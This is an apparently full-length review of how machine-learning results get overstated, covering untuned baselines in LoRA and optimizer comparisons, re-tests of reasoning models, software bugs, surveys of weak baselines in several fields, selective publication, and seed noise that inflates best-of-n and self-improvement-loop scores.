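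$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $h$ is its output, $r$ is the width of the thin matrices (the rank) and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant.

Papers on newer variants have reported large improvements. PiSSA, which starts $A$ and $B$ from the strongest directions in $W$, reported a gain of about 10% on school maths problems. DoRA reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions, and LoFT reported a further 40.0% over DoRA.

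Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine of its variants on the same models and data, with the same number of passes through the data, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. On maths with a small Qwen model, all ten methods scored within 0.84 points of each other. The team also ran plain LoRA and four of the variants on three larger models, where the gaps were between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

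Their results for a one-billion-parameter Gemma model show how using the same setting for every method can make one method look best. The numbers are maths accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

When PiSSA and LoRA share a learning rate of 0.0002, PiSSA leads by 3.1 points, but at 0.0011 it trails by 4.3. With each method at its own best rate, they differ by 0.2 points. A researcher who tuned the rate for PiSSA and then ran LoRA at the same rate, believing this was fair, would have found a lead large enough to publish.

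There is a reason the best rates differ. In classical theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to how sharply the loss curves at the current weights:

$$\eta^* \propto \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. On the small Qwen model, PiSSA's starting point was about ten times as sharply curved as LoRA's, and its best learning rate was about ten times lower.

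*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found the same effect with a different variant, LoRA-GA. At a very low learning rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on school maths problems and plain LoRA scored 52.8%, but such gains often disappeared in a full sweep of learning rates.

Small differences remain. PiSSA did up to 1.7 points worse than LoRA at low ranks and slightly better at high ones. Lee and colleagues also point to LoRA-One, a variant they did not test. Its paper did sweep the learning rate and still reported a gain of about 2%, which is much more believable than 40%, partly because it is smaller.

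### Reasoning models under one evaluation

Developers usually improve a language model's mathematical ability with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. By early 2025, many small teams were publishing models improved with one of these methods.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested these published models without retraining them. They ran every model on the same evaluation software and hardware, gave each the prompt format it expected, and tuned its sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words. They also averaged ten runs on the smallest benchmarks. One of these, AIME'24, has only 30 competition problems, so one problem changes a score by 3.3 percentage points.

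The reported gains for OpenRS, a set of three models trained by reinforcement learning, were 10 to 15%. In the re-test on AIME'24, the models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the model they were trained from. None of these differences was statistically significant.

DeepScaleR started from the same model, and its scores were still clearly higher when others re-tested it. Its developers reported 43.1% on AIME'24, about 14 points above the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points, and found a gain of 8.0 points on the following year's problems. They describe the improvement as robust across benchmarks, though it was only half a point on Minerva, one of the six.

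Supervised fine-tuning did even better. OpenThinker, trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on the newer problems, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model. Open Reasoner Zero, a reinforcement-learning model, also beat the standard instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of the six benchmarks.

In a related critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracy that seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models reported for the model before reinforcement learning with official or standardized figures. In most of the seven, the paper's figure was much too low. The best known of them, "Spurious Rewards", reported that training on random rewards raised a Qwen model's accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems by 21.4 points, close to the 28.8 points from correct rewards.

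The paper reported a starting score of about 49% for the model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Against that baseline, random rewards would have added only about 6 points. This estimate combines scores from two evaluation setups, though, and a better setup might also have raised the score after training. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without re-running the trained models, so they showed that the evidence for the gains was poor but not how large the gains were.

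### Errors that tuning would not fix

Some weak baselines come from broken software. *Mixed-policy* methods combine supervised and reinforcement learning in a single stage, and several papers reported that this beats supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of the reported advantage to two bugs in the software used to train the supervised baseline.

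The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch of examples is too big for the graphics processor's memory, the software works through it in pieces and adds up their gradients, the directions in which the weights should move. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed passed on only the first piece's gradient, so most of each batch had no effect on the weights. A second bug, in another library, averaged the error within each piece before averaging across pieces, which made words in sparsely filled pieces count too much. Fixing both bugs raised the supervised baseline from 48.3 to 54.0 points. The new methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug lowered only the baseline's score.

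The paper on a method called SRFT used a supervised baseline without the bug, but trained it with a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used. SRFT's published lead of 6.2 points over that baseline fell to 2.1 against a better-tuned one. The paper on Prefix-RFT took the faulty baseline from an earlier paper, just as metric learning papers had copied bad scores from 2016.

With the bugs fixed, the ordinary two-stage pipeline averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best of five mixed-policy methods. On a Llama model the margin was 22.2 points. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only two of the five methods, once each, and used published scores for the rest. One mixed-policy method, SRFT, still led the pipeline by 2.6 points on three benchmarks outside mathematics. The two-stage pipeline is a much better baseline than people had thought, but mixed-policy training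 may still have some benefit.

In another case the researchers had not run the baseline at the setting they were comparing. *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026) is about search indexes that go stale as items are deleted and need occasional repair passes. An earlier version of the paper reported that a clever repair schedule beat a fixed one by 1.34 points at about one pass. The researchers had run the fixed schedule only with no passes and with four or more, so they estimated its score at one pass by drawing a straight line between its scores at zero and four. That estimate gave one pass 25% of the total possible benefit, but when the team ran it, one pass delivered 50.6%. The estimate had understated the baseline by about 1.6 points, more than the claimed gain, and in direct comparisons the clever schedule did slightly worse than the fixed one.

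A gain can also shrink without disappearing. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026) audits ways of dividing a fixed number of attempts among problems when a neural network searches for good solutions. If the same stored attempts are used to choose the division and to measure its benefit, lucky results look like a benefit of the division. With separate attempts for each step, a gain of 3 to 5% remained on an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar problems.

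### Optimizers: smaller gains that survived

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The usual one for language models is AdamW. For each weight $w$ it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient, and at each step it makes the change

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

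Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat a layer's weights as one matrix. Muon starts from the averaged gradient matrix, whose singular value decomposition is $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. It drops $\Sigma$ and uses roughly $UV^\top$ as the update, so strong and weak directions in the gradient get steps of equal size.

Papers on new optimizers typically claimed to train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of them with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Architecture and data were the same for all. The tuning worked like this:

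1. Start from settings close to those in the optimizer's own paper.
2. Vary one hyperparameter over a grid while holding the others fixed, and keep a new value if the validation loss falls by more than 0.003.
3. Repeat until no single change helps.
4. Do this at several model and data sizes, note which hyperparameters need different values as the size changes, and fit a formula that predicts those values for the largest model.

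The speedup is the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. AdamW's amount is estimated from a power law fitted to its results at four data sizes. This resembles the shortcut that failed for the search index, but a power law can account for the bend that a straight line misses.

Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, which is as much as most of the new optimizers claimed. Such large errors are easy to make because language-model loss falls very slowly with compute. If loss $L$ goes as $C^{-a}$ for compute $C$, then

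$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{a}\,\frac{dL}{L}$$

and $a$ can be as low as 0.05. A loss that is 2% too high then looks like a 40% difference in compute.

With every optimizer tuned, the best speedup over AdamW was 1.4x, and at 1.2 billion parameters it was only about 1.1x. Models of that size trained with Muon and AdamW scored about the same on ordinary benchmarks, averaging 67.0% and 67.2%. The SOAP paper had claimed a speedup of 1.4x, close to the measured value, and was one of the few papers in which AdamW was tuned separately.

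*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the larger models. The team tuned each optimizer on a small model, then used rules suited to that optimizer to adjust the learning rate and weight decay as model size changed. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speedup of about 1.4 times in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team kept the settings constant instead, the advantage shrank quickly with size.

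The 2025 reality check appears to have under-tuned Muon at the largest size. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon's weight decay has to shrink as the network gets wider, but Wen and colleagues kept it fixed because they had classed only Muon's learning rate as needing adjustment with size. They did adjust AdamW's weight decay, and AdamW was the only optimizer whose predicted settings they checked with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters.

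The follow-up *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the shrinking gain to weight decay. Plain Muon again gained about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters, but a version that holds the norm of the weight matrices constant, which makes weight decay unnecessary, gained 20 to 30%. The team invented this version, so the result needs an outside re-run, but two groups that disagreed on the numbers now largely agree on why the gain shrinks.

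At larger scales, the evidence favours the new optimizers. The 2025 study had extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) report that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW when training models of several billion parameters on trillions of tokens.

All these speedups leave out the time the optimizer itself takes, and Muon's matrix arithmetic adds to that time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 candidate settings each for Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two small image classifiers, then ran the best settings with five seeds. For the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. But its optimizer took 56 to 70% of the training time, against 6 to 9% for AdamW. For the same training time,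 AdamW did better on both language models, while Muon still did better on the image classifiers. The optimizer's extra time matters less for larger models and faster implementations, so this doesn't contradict NVIDIA's result.

An equal tuning budget can still favour one side. With one randomly drawn setting instead of 23, Muon fell 13.7% short of its best result on average, and AdamW fell 7.5% short. With ten settings, both shortfalls were under 1%. A comparison that gave both a very small budget would therefore have made Muon look worse than it is.

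The AlgoPerf competition measures how long each submitted training algorithm takes to reach a target score on each of several tasks. All entries train the same models on the same hardware. In one track, each entry gets five trials per task, with settings drawn from a search space the entrants supply. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report that a version of Shampoo won this track and trained about 28% faster than the organisers' tuned baseline, a relative of AdamW. The other track allows no outside tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no planned decrease in the learning rate, won it with a gain of about 8%.

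The second track has since had a new round, with 13 entries and nine tasks. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* that an updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again. An entry whose settings made it equivalent to well-tuned AdamW came second. The better of two Muon entries came sixth, although it would have come first if all the targets had been 12% easier. So Muon seems good at getting close to a target quickly, at least when every task uses the same group of settings.

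### Which fields get a reality check

These cases are a biased sample, so they don't show that most published gains are illusory. Researchers re-run a literature when they already suspect it. Before their re-runs, Lee and colleagues went through 64 LoRA papers and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. Hochlehnert and colleagues started from a growing number of inconsistent results, and Chandak and colleagues picked papers that had caused surprise on social media. A re-run is also easier to publish if it overturns an earlier result.

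A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let $p$ be the share of all fields where the gains are mostly illusory, and suppose such a field is $k$ times as likely as a sound one to get a published reality check. Among the checked fields, the share $q$ with illusory gains then satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 80% of checked fields turned out badly, and let $k$ be how many times likelier a bad field is to be checked than a good one. The share of bad fields overall is then 80% if $k$ is 1, 44% if $k$ is 5, and 29% if $k$ is 10. Nobody has measured $k$, so we can't use the re-run studies to estimate how often published gains are illusory in general. The studies do show that illusory gains occur in active, well-regarded fields and that peer review often misses them.

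AlgoPerf avoids part of this problem because its entrants volunteered and weren't picked for looking suspicious. Of the 18 entries in the first competition, six beat the baseline, five in one track and one in the other. That fraction isn't an estimate for published papers either, because an entry had to do well on many tasks at once and could fail by running out of memory.

The rate probably differs a lot between kinds of method, too. In the re-test of reasoning models, only one of nine reinforcement-learning models built on the same small model improved robustly, whereas supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions helped in nearly every case. Knowing only that a claim comes from machine learning therefore gives a reader little basis for judging it. It is more useful to know whether the paper tuned its baseline separately, as SOAP did.

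The table lists the main cases in this section. Gains in points are differences in percentage scores unless it gives another unit.

| Area | Year of re-run | Claimed gain | Surviving gain | Main cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction, newer designs against the LSTM | 2017 | Lower perplexity | None; tuned LSTM ahead by 4.1 and 7.1 | Poorly tuned LSTM |
| Generative adversarial networks | 2018 | Better images than the 2014 original | No consistent gain | Unequal tuning |
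| Domain generalization | 2020 | Better accuracy than plain training | At most 1 point on average | Weak version of plain training |
| Optimizers, Wen and colleagues | 2025 | Mostly 1.4 to 2 times as fast | Up to 1.4 times; 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters | AdamW's learning rate |
| Optimizers, Qiu and colleagues | 2025 | Up to 2 times as fast (Muon) | About 1.4 times at all sizes tested | Settings not adjusted to model size |
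| Shampoo in AlgoPerf | 2025 | Competition entry | About 28% faster | Gain survived |
| Schedule-Free AdamW in AlgoPerf | 2025 | Competition entry | About 8% faster; first again in 2026 | Gain survived |
| Reasoning, OpenRS | 2025 | 10 to 15% | None significant | Small benchmarks and noisy evaluation |
| Reasoning, DeepScaleR | 2025 | About 14 points on AIME'24 | 8.3 points | Gain partly survived |
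| Mixed-policy training, SRFT | 2026 | 6.2 points over supervised fine-tuning | 2.1 points; behind the two-stage pipeline on maths | Baseline's learning rate; software bugs in related papers |
| LoRA variants | 2026 | About 10 to 40% | Within 1 to 2% of plain LoRA | Learning rate not tuned per method |
| Search-index repair | 2026 | 1.34 points | None | Baseline estimated from a straight line |

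## Surveys that count weak baselines and missing negative results

The re-run studies mostly covered fields that already looked suspicious, so they can't show how common weak baselines are. Another approach is to read many papers in a field and count how many used weak baselines. A survey can cover far more papers than anyone could re-run, but the people doing it have to judge most of them from the text alone.

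### Solvers for fluid equations

Physicists describe flowing air and water with partial differential equations, which relate how quantities such as speed and pressure change over space and time. Standard numerical solvers compute the flow on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to get the answer faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked which methods these networks had been compared against.

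They tried to find every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the speed of its method, or a proxy such as grid size, with that of a standard solver. They went through the publication lists of all the authors they knew in the area, then through every article citing either of two key papers. Whenever an article qualified, they added its co-authors to their list of authors. The search ended in April 2023 with 258 authors and 358 candidate articles. Of the 82 articles that qualified, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver.

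McGreivy and Hakim checked the main claim of each of the 76 against two rules:

1. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal runtime. Many authors timed the very accurate solver that had produced their training data against a much less accurate network. By that method a solver can be faster than itself, because it runs faster on a coarse grid than on a fine one.
2. The standard solver must be an efficient one for that equation. Good solvers can be orders of magnitude faster than poor ones, and it takes expertise to know which is which.

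Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule. Just over 40 broke the first, 25 broke the second, and a few broke both. The 14 that passed tended to report smaller gains.

The verdicts depend on the judgement of two critics, McGreivy and Hakim, but they let an article pass if they were unsure whether it had followed a rule. They also wrote to each article's authors and got 15 replies. Seven agreed with the verdicts and six disagreed, and McGreivy and Hakim changed six of the 76 entries as a result.

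### A decade of gains in search that did not add up

Text search has an unusually long record of comparable scores. At the yearly Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), teams run their search systems on the same documents and queries, and human assessors judge which documents are relevant. Other researchers use these test collections for years afterwards, so a reader can compare later scores with those of the original entrants.

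*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the scores that papers at two leading conferences reported on the TREC collections between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but the scores showed little sign of rising over the decade. Armstrong and colleagues found that the baselines were often below the median of the original TREC systems.

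*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion workshop paper, reports that the survey covered 108 papers. Terrier, a search system released in 2005 that anyone could download, beat all but four of the later published results on one collection from the late 1990s. Researchers had also split and recombined 11 base collections into 83, which made low baselines harder to notice. Results did improve steadily on one task, finding the key web pages on a topic.

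The survey's finding about weak baselines still holds, but people often go too far and cite the survey as proof that search had stopped improving. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that the best TREC scores in the survey's graphs usually came from systems that used the long version of each query, while many later papers used only the short title. When they compared only short-query results, later papers had beaten the best TREC system more than once on every collection they re-plotted, and on two collections most published results had beaten it.

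Gains over a weak baseline may not add up, because a new technique adds nothing if it exploits information that a strong system already uses. Kharazmi and colleagues tested this by applying nine versions of techniques that rearrange search results to cover the different things a query might mean to 71 systems submitted to TREC. One version significantly improved 95% of the weak systems, 60% of the medium ones and 10% of the strong ones. A researcher who had tried it only on a weak system would have reported a real, repeatable improvement that was of almost no use to anyone with a strong system.

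Weak baselines remained common after the criticism. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examined 109 papers that reported scores on a TREC collection from 2004. In 33% of them, the baseline scored below the median system originally submitted to TREC, and in 60%, even the best result was below that of a standard method run on default settings. Only six papers beat the best original system. Lin (2018) had prompted this count by arguing that neural networks were not improving search when training data was limited, but withdrew the criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021). By then, models pretrained on large amounts of text had clearly improved search. A field can therefore have weak baselines for twenty years and still make a real advance, which may be hard to distinguish from the earlier claims.

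### Pruning papers that rarely meet

Pruning shrinks a trained network by removing weights, ideally without losing accuracy. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) tried to determine which pruning method works best, but could not do so from the published results. They collected 81 papers by searching conference proceedings and following each paper's comparisons to the papers that introduced the rival methods. More than a quarter of the 81 compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. Dozens of the methods had never been tested in any later paper.

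Readers can't make the missing comparisons themselves from the published tables. The 81 papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 of them. Most papers also reported no more than three points on the tradeoff curve between size and accuracy, so two methods tested on the same network could still be impossible to compare.

A missing comparison is harder to correct afterwards than a badly tuned baseline. Someone who finds a low baseline score in a recommender paper can look up a better one, but a paper that includes no rival method has no score to check. Blalock and colleagues still found that pruning works, since many groups had compressed networks with little loss of accuracy. They also concluded that switching to a better network design usually helps more, and few pruning papers had included that as a baseline. Three years later,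 Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* that several pruning papers had also used severely sub-optimal hyperparameters.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Language models have made these surveys much less work. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used them to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph learning, where the data are items joined by links, such as articles joined by citations. 67.1% of the papers reported a significantly lower score for at least one method than another paper had already published for it. In 38.5% of the cases where a better score had already been published, using that score would have closed at least half of the gap between the method's reported score and the best known result.

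The 67.1% is less alarming than it sounds, because the papers average about 31 results each. If every result had a 3.5% chance of falling short of an earlier one, 67% of papers would contain at least one such result. The best earlier score may also be partly luck or come from a slightly different test procedure. The counts for single datasets are more informative. On the Actor dataset, 29.6% of individual results were below the best value on record. On Cornell, every graph method in 57.3% of the papers scored below the best known score for a plain network that ignores the links. Low scores were rarer on the datasets of the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a public leaderboard where authors can look up the current best.

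For *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) had pairs of researchers read 347 medical imaging papers from a 2023 conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform existing methods, but only 13% of the papers on classifying images and 10% of those on outlining structures in images had run a significance test. For classification, the median lead was one percentage point, which is five images on the median test set of 500.

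Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the probability that each paper's top method was no better than the runner-up. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and exceeded 30% in 58% of them. A paper in the 86% could still be right that its method is better. The estimate depends on how often two models get the same images right, which papers rarely report, so the team had to borrow typical values from other datasets. It accounts only for luck in the choice of test images, so a paper with a low probability could still have a badly tuned baseline.

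The shares in these surveys should not be averaged into one rate for machine learning, because each survey counted something different. Some counted only what papers left out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) covers papers that compare systems by having a language model judge their answers. A model labeled a random sample of 320 papers, and of those that qualified for the count, only about 20% reported repeating the evaluation and about 46% reported any measure of uncertainty. The survey notes that a paper that omits this information may still have reached the right conclusion.

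### From a share of papers to the error in one paper

A count can establish how common a practice is in a body of text. It can't establish how large the error is in any one paper. McGreivy and Hakim's survey shows this well, because they also re-ran ten of the articles against stronger solvers. These are four of the ten, all of which had counted as having a weak baseline:

| Machine-learning solver | Published result | Result against a stronger baseline |
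|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Kochkov and colleagues | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Bar-Sinai and colleagues | 4 to 8 times fewer grid values | 2 to 4 times fewer grid values |

The last claim was too high by a factor of about two, and the DeepONet claim by a factor of about 240. The standard solver beat the neural network in seven of the ten re-runs, but in the other three the network kept part of its advantage. Knowing that 79% of articles had a weak baseline would not help a reader guess which outcome applied to a particular article.

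Sometimes a reader can't tell from an article whether its baseline was weak. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, adapted McGreivy and Hakim's rules to programs that design stiff, light structures. They drew a random sample of articles and had language models judge the 28 that claimed a speedup. The models found that eight (29%) broke the equal-quality rule and that none demonstrably broke the efficient-baseline rule. But 15 of the 28 gave too little detail to tell whether the baseline was efficient, and a baseline with an unknown solver was counted as passing. If all 15 baselines were inefficient and belonged to articles other than the eight, 82% of the articles would have broken at least one rule.

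The verdicts also varied with the judge. On the equal-quality rule, the two models' agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Yang and Wang reviewed the verdicts themselves, they counted 11 failures instead of eight. Ritzert found that models copy numbers out of tables very reliably. Deciding whether a comparison is fair is much harder, so a count that depends on such decisions needs to be checked by a second reviewer.

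Yang and Wang learned much more by running the code. The published timings for one design program, OAT, implied that it was 134 times as fast as the standard method. When they ran the same two programs on their own computer, OAT was 78.6 times as fast. Two further comparisons, which nobody could have worked out from the article, reduced the factor again. It fell to 18.6 with an efficient implementation of the same standard method, and to about 3.5 when that implementation was stopped once its design was as good as OAT's.

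Yang and Wang had picked OAT for close study, but they also tried to re-run every speed claim in their random sample that came with public code. They got code running for six of the seven claims and could make a fair comparison for four. The speed advantage held up in two of those, shrank in one, and reversed in one. The sample is tiny, but Yang and Wang did not choose these articles because they looked wrong.

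Automated re-runs may eventually cover as many papers as a survey, with the precision of an experiment. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* moves toward this by having a language model build the baseline that a paper lacks. These baselines typically closed 95.5% of the gap between a trivial guess and the published score. This method produces a separate figure for each paper, which a survey of texts can't do.

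### When papers report only gains

Weak baselines make failures look like successes, and selective publication hides the remaining failures. To measure the effect of selective publication, McGreivy and Hakim examined the abstracts of the 400 articles that cited one well-known paper in their field. Of the 232 abstracts that described results as good or bad, 220 reported only good results, 12 reported both, and none reported only bad results.

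They also looked at physics-informed neural networks, which almost everyone in the field knows to be slow. These networks can take hours to solve an equation that a standard solver handles in seconds or minutes. Of 60 articles using them, only five (8%) mentioned their speed relative to standard solvers in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles that claimed to be faster. This exaggerates the difference, because the survey included those 76 only if they reported a speed comparison somewhere. But 53 of the 60 articles gave no speed comparison anywhere, even though their authors had run a standard solver to check accuracy and must have noticed how long it took.

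A hypothetical field shows how this affects a reader. Researchers try 100 ideas, of which 20 work, and publish all 20. Of the 80 that don't work, 16 look like gains because of a weak baseline or a lucky run, and the researchers publish those too. They don't publish the other 64.

| | Published as a gain | Never published |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ideas that work | 20 | 0 |
| 80 ideas that don't | 16 | 64 |

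The reader sees 36 papers reporting gains, of which 16, or 44%, are false. No failure is visible. In general, if a share $s$ of ideas work and a failing idea has a probability $f$ of looking like a gain, the false share of published gains is

$$\frac{f(1-s)}{s+f(1-s)}$$

Better baselines that cut $f$ from 20% to 5% would lower it to 17%. In a harder field where only 5% of ideas work, with $f$ still at 20%, it would be 79%.

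Publishing the 64 failures would still leave 16 of the 36 positive papers (44%) wrong, but readers would know that 36 of 100 attempts had reported a gain. With a rough value for $f$ from re-run studies, they could then work out that about 20 of the ideas were good. Without the failures, they can't do this calculation. The same 36 papers could come from 36 good ideas or from 180 worthless ones, since 20% of 180 is 36.

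The problem gets worse when several groups try the same idea. If five groups independently test a worthless idea, each with a 20% chance of a publishable gain, the chance that at least one gets such a gain is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. If they published every result, readers would on average see four failures for each success. If they publish only gains, readers see only the lucky result, which looks like a discovery. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) points out that AI systems also train on this filtered record, although whether they inherit the distortion is a separate question.

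In psychology, some journals publish Registered Reports, which they agree to publish before anyone knows the results, so the decision doesn't depend on what the study finds. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may save the format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the difference. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that machine-learning journals and conferences adopt Registered Reports too.

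## Seed noise and the gain produced by picking the best run

A useless idea can look like an improvement even against a strong baseline if the researcher reports a lucky run. The size of this false gain depends on how much scores vary between runs and how many runs the researcher could choose from.

### How far the best run lies above the average

Suppose one configuration, run with different seeds, gives scores that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (the seed noise). About two thirds of single runs land within one $\sigma$ of the mean. If a researcher makes $n$ runs and reports only the highest, the reported score is on average

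$$\mathbb{E}[\max(x_1,\dots,x_n)] = \mu + \kappa_n\sigma, \qquad \kappa_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a value drawn from it is below $x$. The product $n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the density for one of the $n$ runs landing at $x$ and the others landing below it.

| Runs | Best run's average excess over the mean | The same in points, if σ = 0.4 | Typical error of the average of all runs |
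|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.47 | 0.45σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.62 | 0.32σ |
| 40 | 2.16σ | 0.86 | 0.16σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.00 | 0.10σ |

Suppose two methods are equally good, with $\sigma$ = 0.4 points for both, and a paper reports the best of 40 runs for the new method and the best of 5 for the baseline. The new method then appears better by 0.86 − 0.47, or about 0.4 points on average. The highest of the 45 runs is equally likely to be any of them, so the new method wins with probability 40/45, or 89%. If the baseline is run only once, the average false gain rises to 0.86 points.

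Giving both methods the same number of runs removes this bias only if the methods are equally noisy. If the new method has a $\sigma$ of 0.8 and the baseline 0.4, comparing the best of ten runs favours the new method by 0.6 points even though their averages are the same.

A loop that keeps any change with a better score has the same problem, because its recorded best is the highest score from all its runs. If none of 100 changes has any effect, the recorded best still ends up 2.5$\sigma$ above the starting score on average. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured the noise in a version of Karpathy's autoresearch on a small desktop computer. The validation loss had a $\sigma$ of 0.038 bits per byte, so 100 useless changes would lower the recorded loss by about 0.095. Halving the batch size, which did help, lowered it by about 0.11. The estimate of $\sigma$ rests on only 26 five-minute runs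 on one machine, and longer training may well be less noisy. The same paper cites a study that ran unchanged training code 693 times and estimated that a check with one seed would accept about one useless change in seven, even if it required a minimum improvement.

Real loops try changes of unequal value, so part of the winner's lead can be real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out how much. In their experiments a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the rewrite that scores best on a small set of questions. The noise comes mostly from the choice of questions instead of the seed, but the arithmetic is the same. If the true effects of the candidates have standard deviation $s$ and the measurement error has standard deviation $e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the other candidates is on average

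$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

Half the lead is real when $s$ equals $e$, and a fifth is real when $s$ is half of $e$. Hu and Tang measured the real share with 16 questions and found that it was between 1% and 51%.

Because of noise, a change that lowers the true score by $e$ still passes a keep-if-better test 16% of the time, and when it does, it appears to raise the score by about $0.5e$.

Hu and Tang fixed their study's design in advance and found that the final recorded score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. The 16-question loops still made real gains of about 14 points on one task. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reported a worse outcome for agents that repeatedly revise themselves. Their recorded gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points, but careful re-evaluation put the real change between +0.4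 and −3.2 points.

### Measurements from 2017 to 2021

Researchers measured seed noise in several fields well before agents ran experiments. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) re-ran two programs that find names in text. Ma and Hovy had reported a score of 91.21% for their program and concluded that it beat Lample and colleagues' program, which scored 90.94%. Over 86 seeds, Ma and Hovy's program had a median of 90.64% and never scored above 91.00%. Lample and colleagues' program had a median of 90.81% over 41 seeds, so ranking the programs by median reversed their order. The values of $\sigma$ were 0.24 and 0.18 points, close to the claimed gain of 0.27.

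Reimers and Gurevych also ran each of 406 random configurations of a similar network twice on this task. The median difference between the two runs was 0.38 points, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.4, the value used in the example above.

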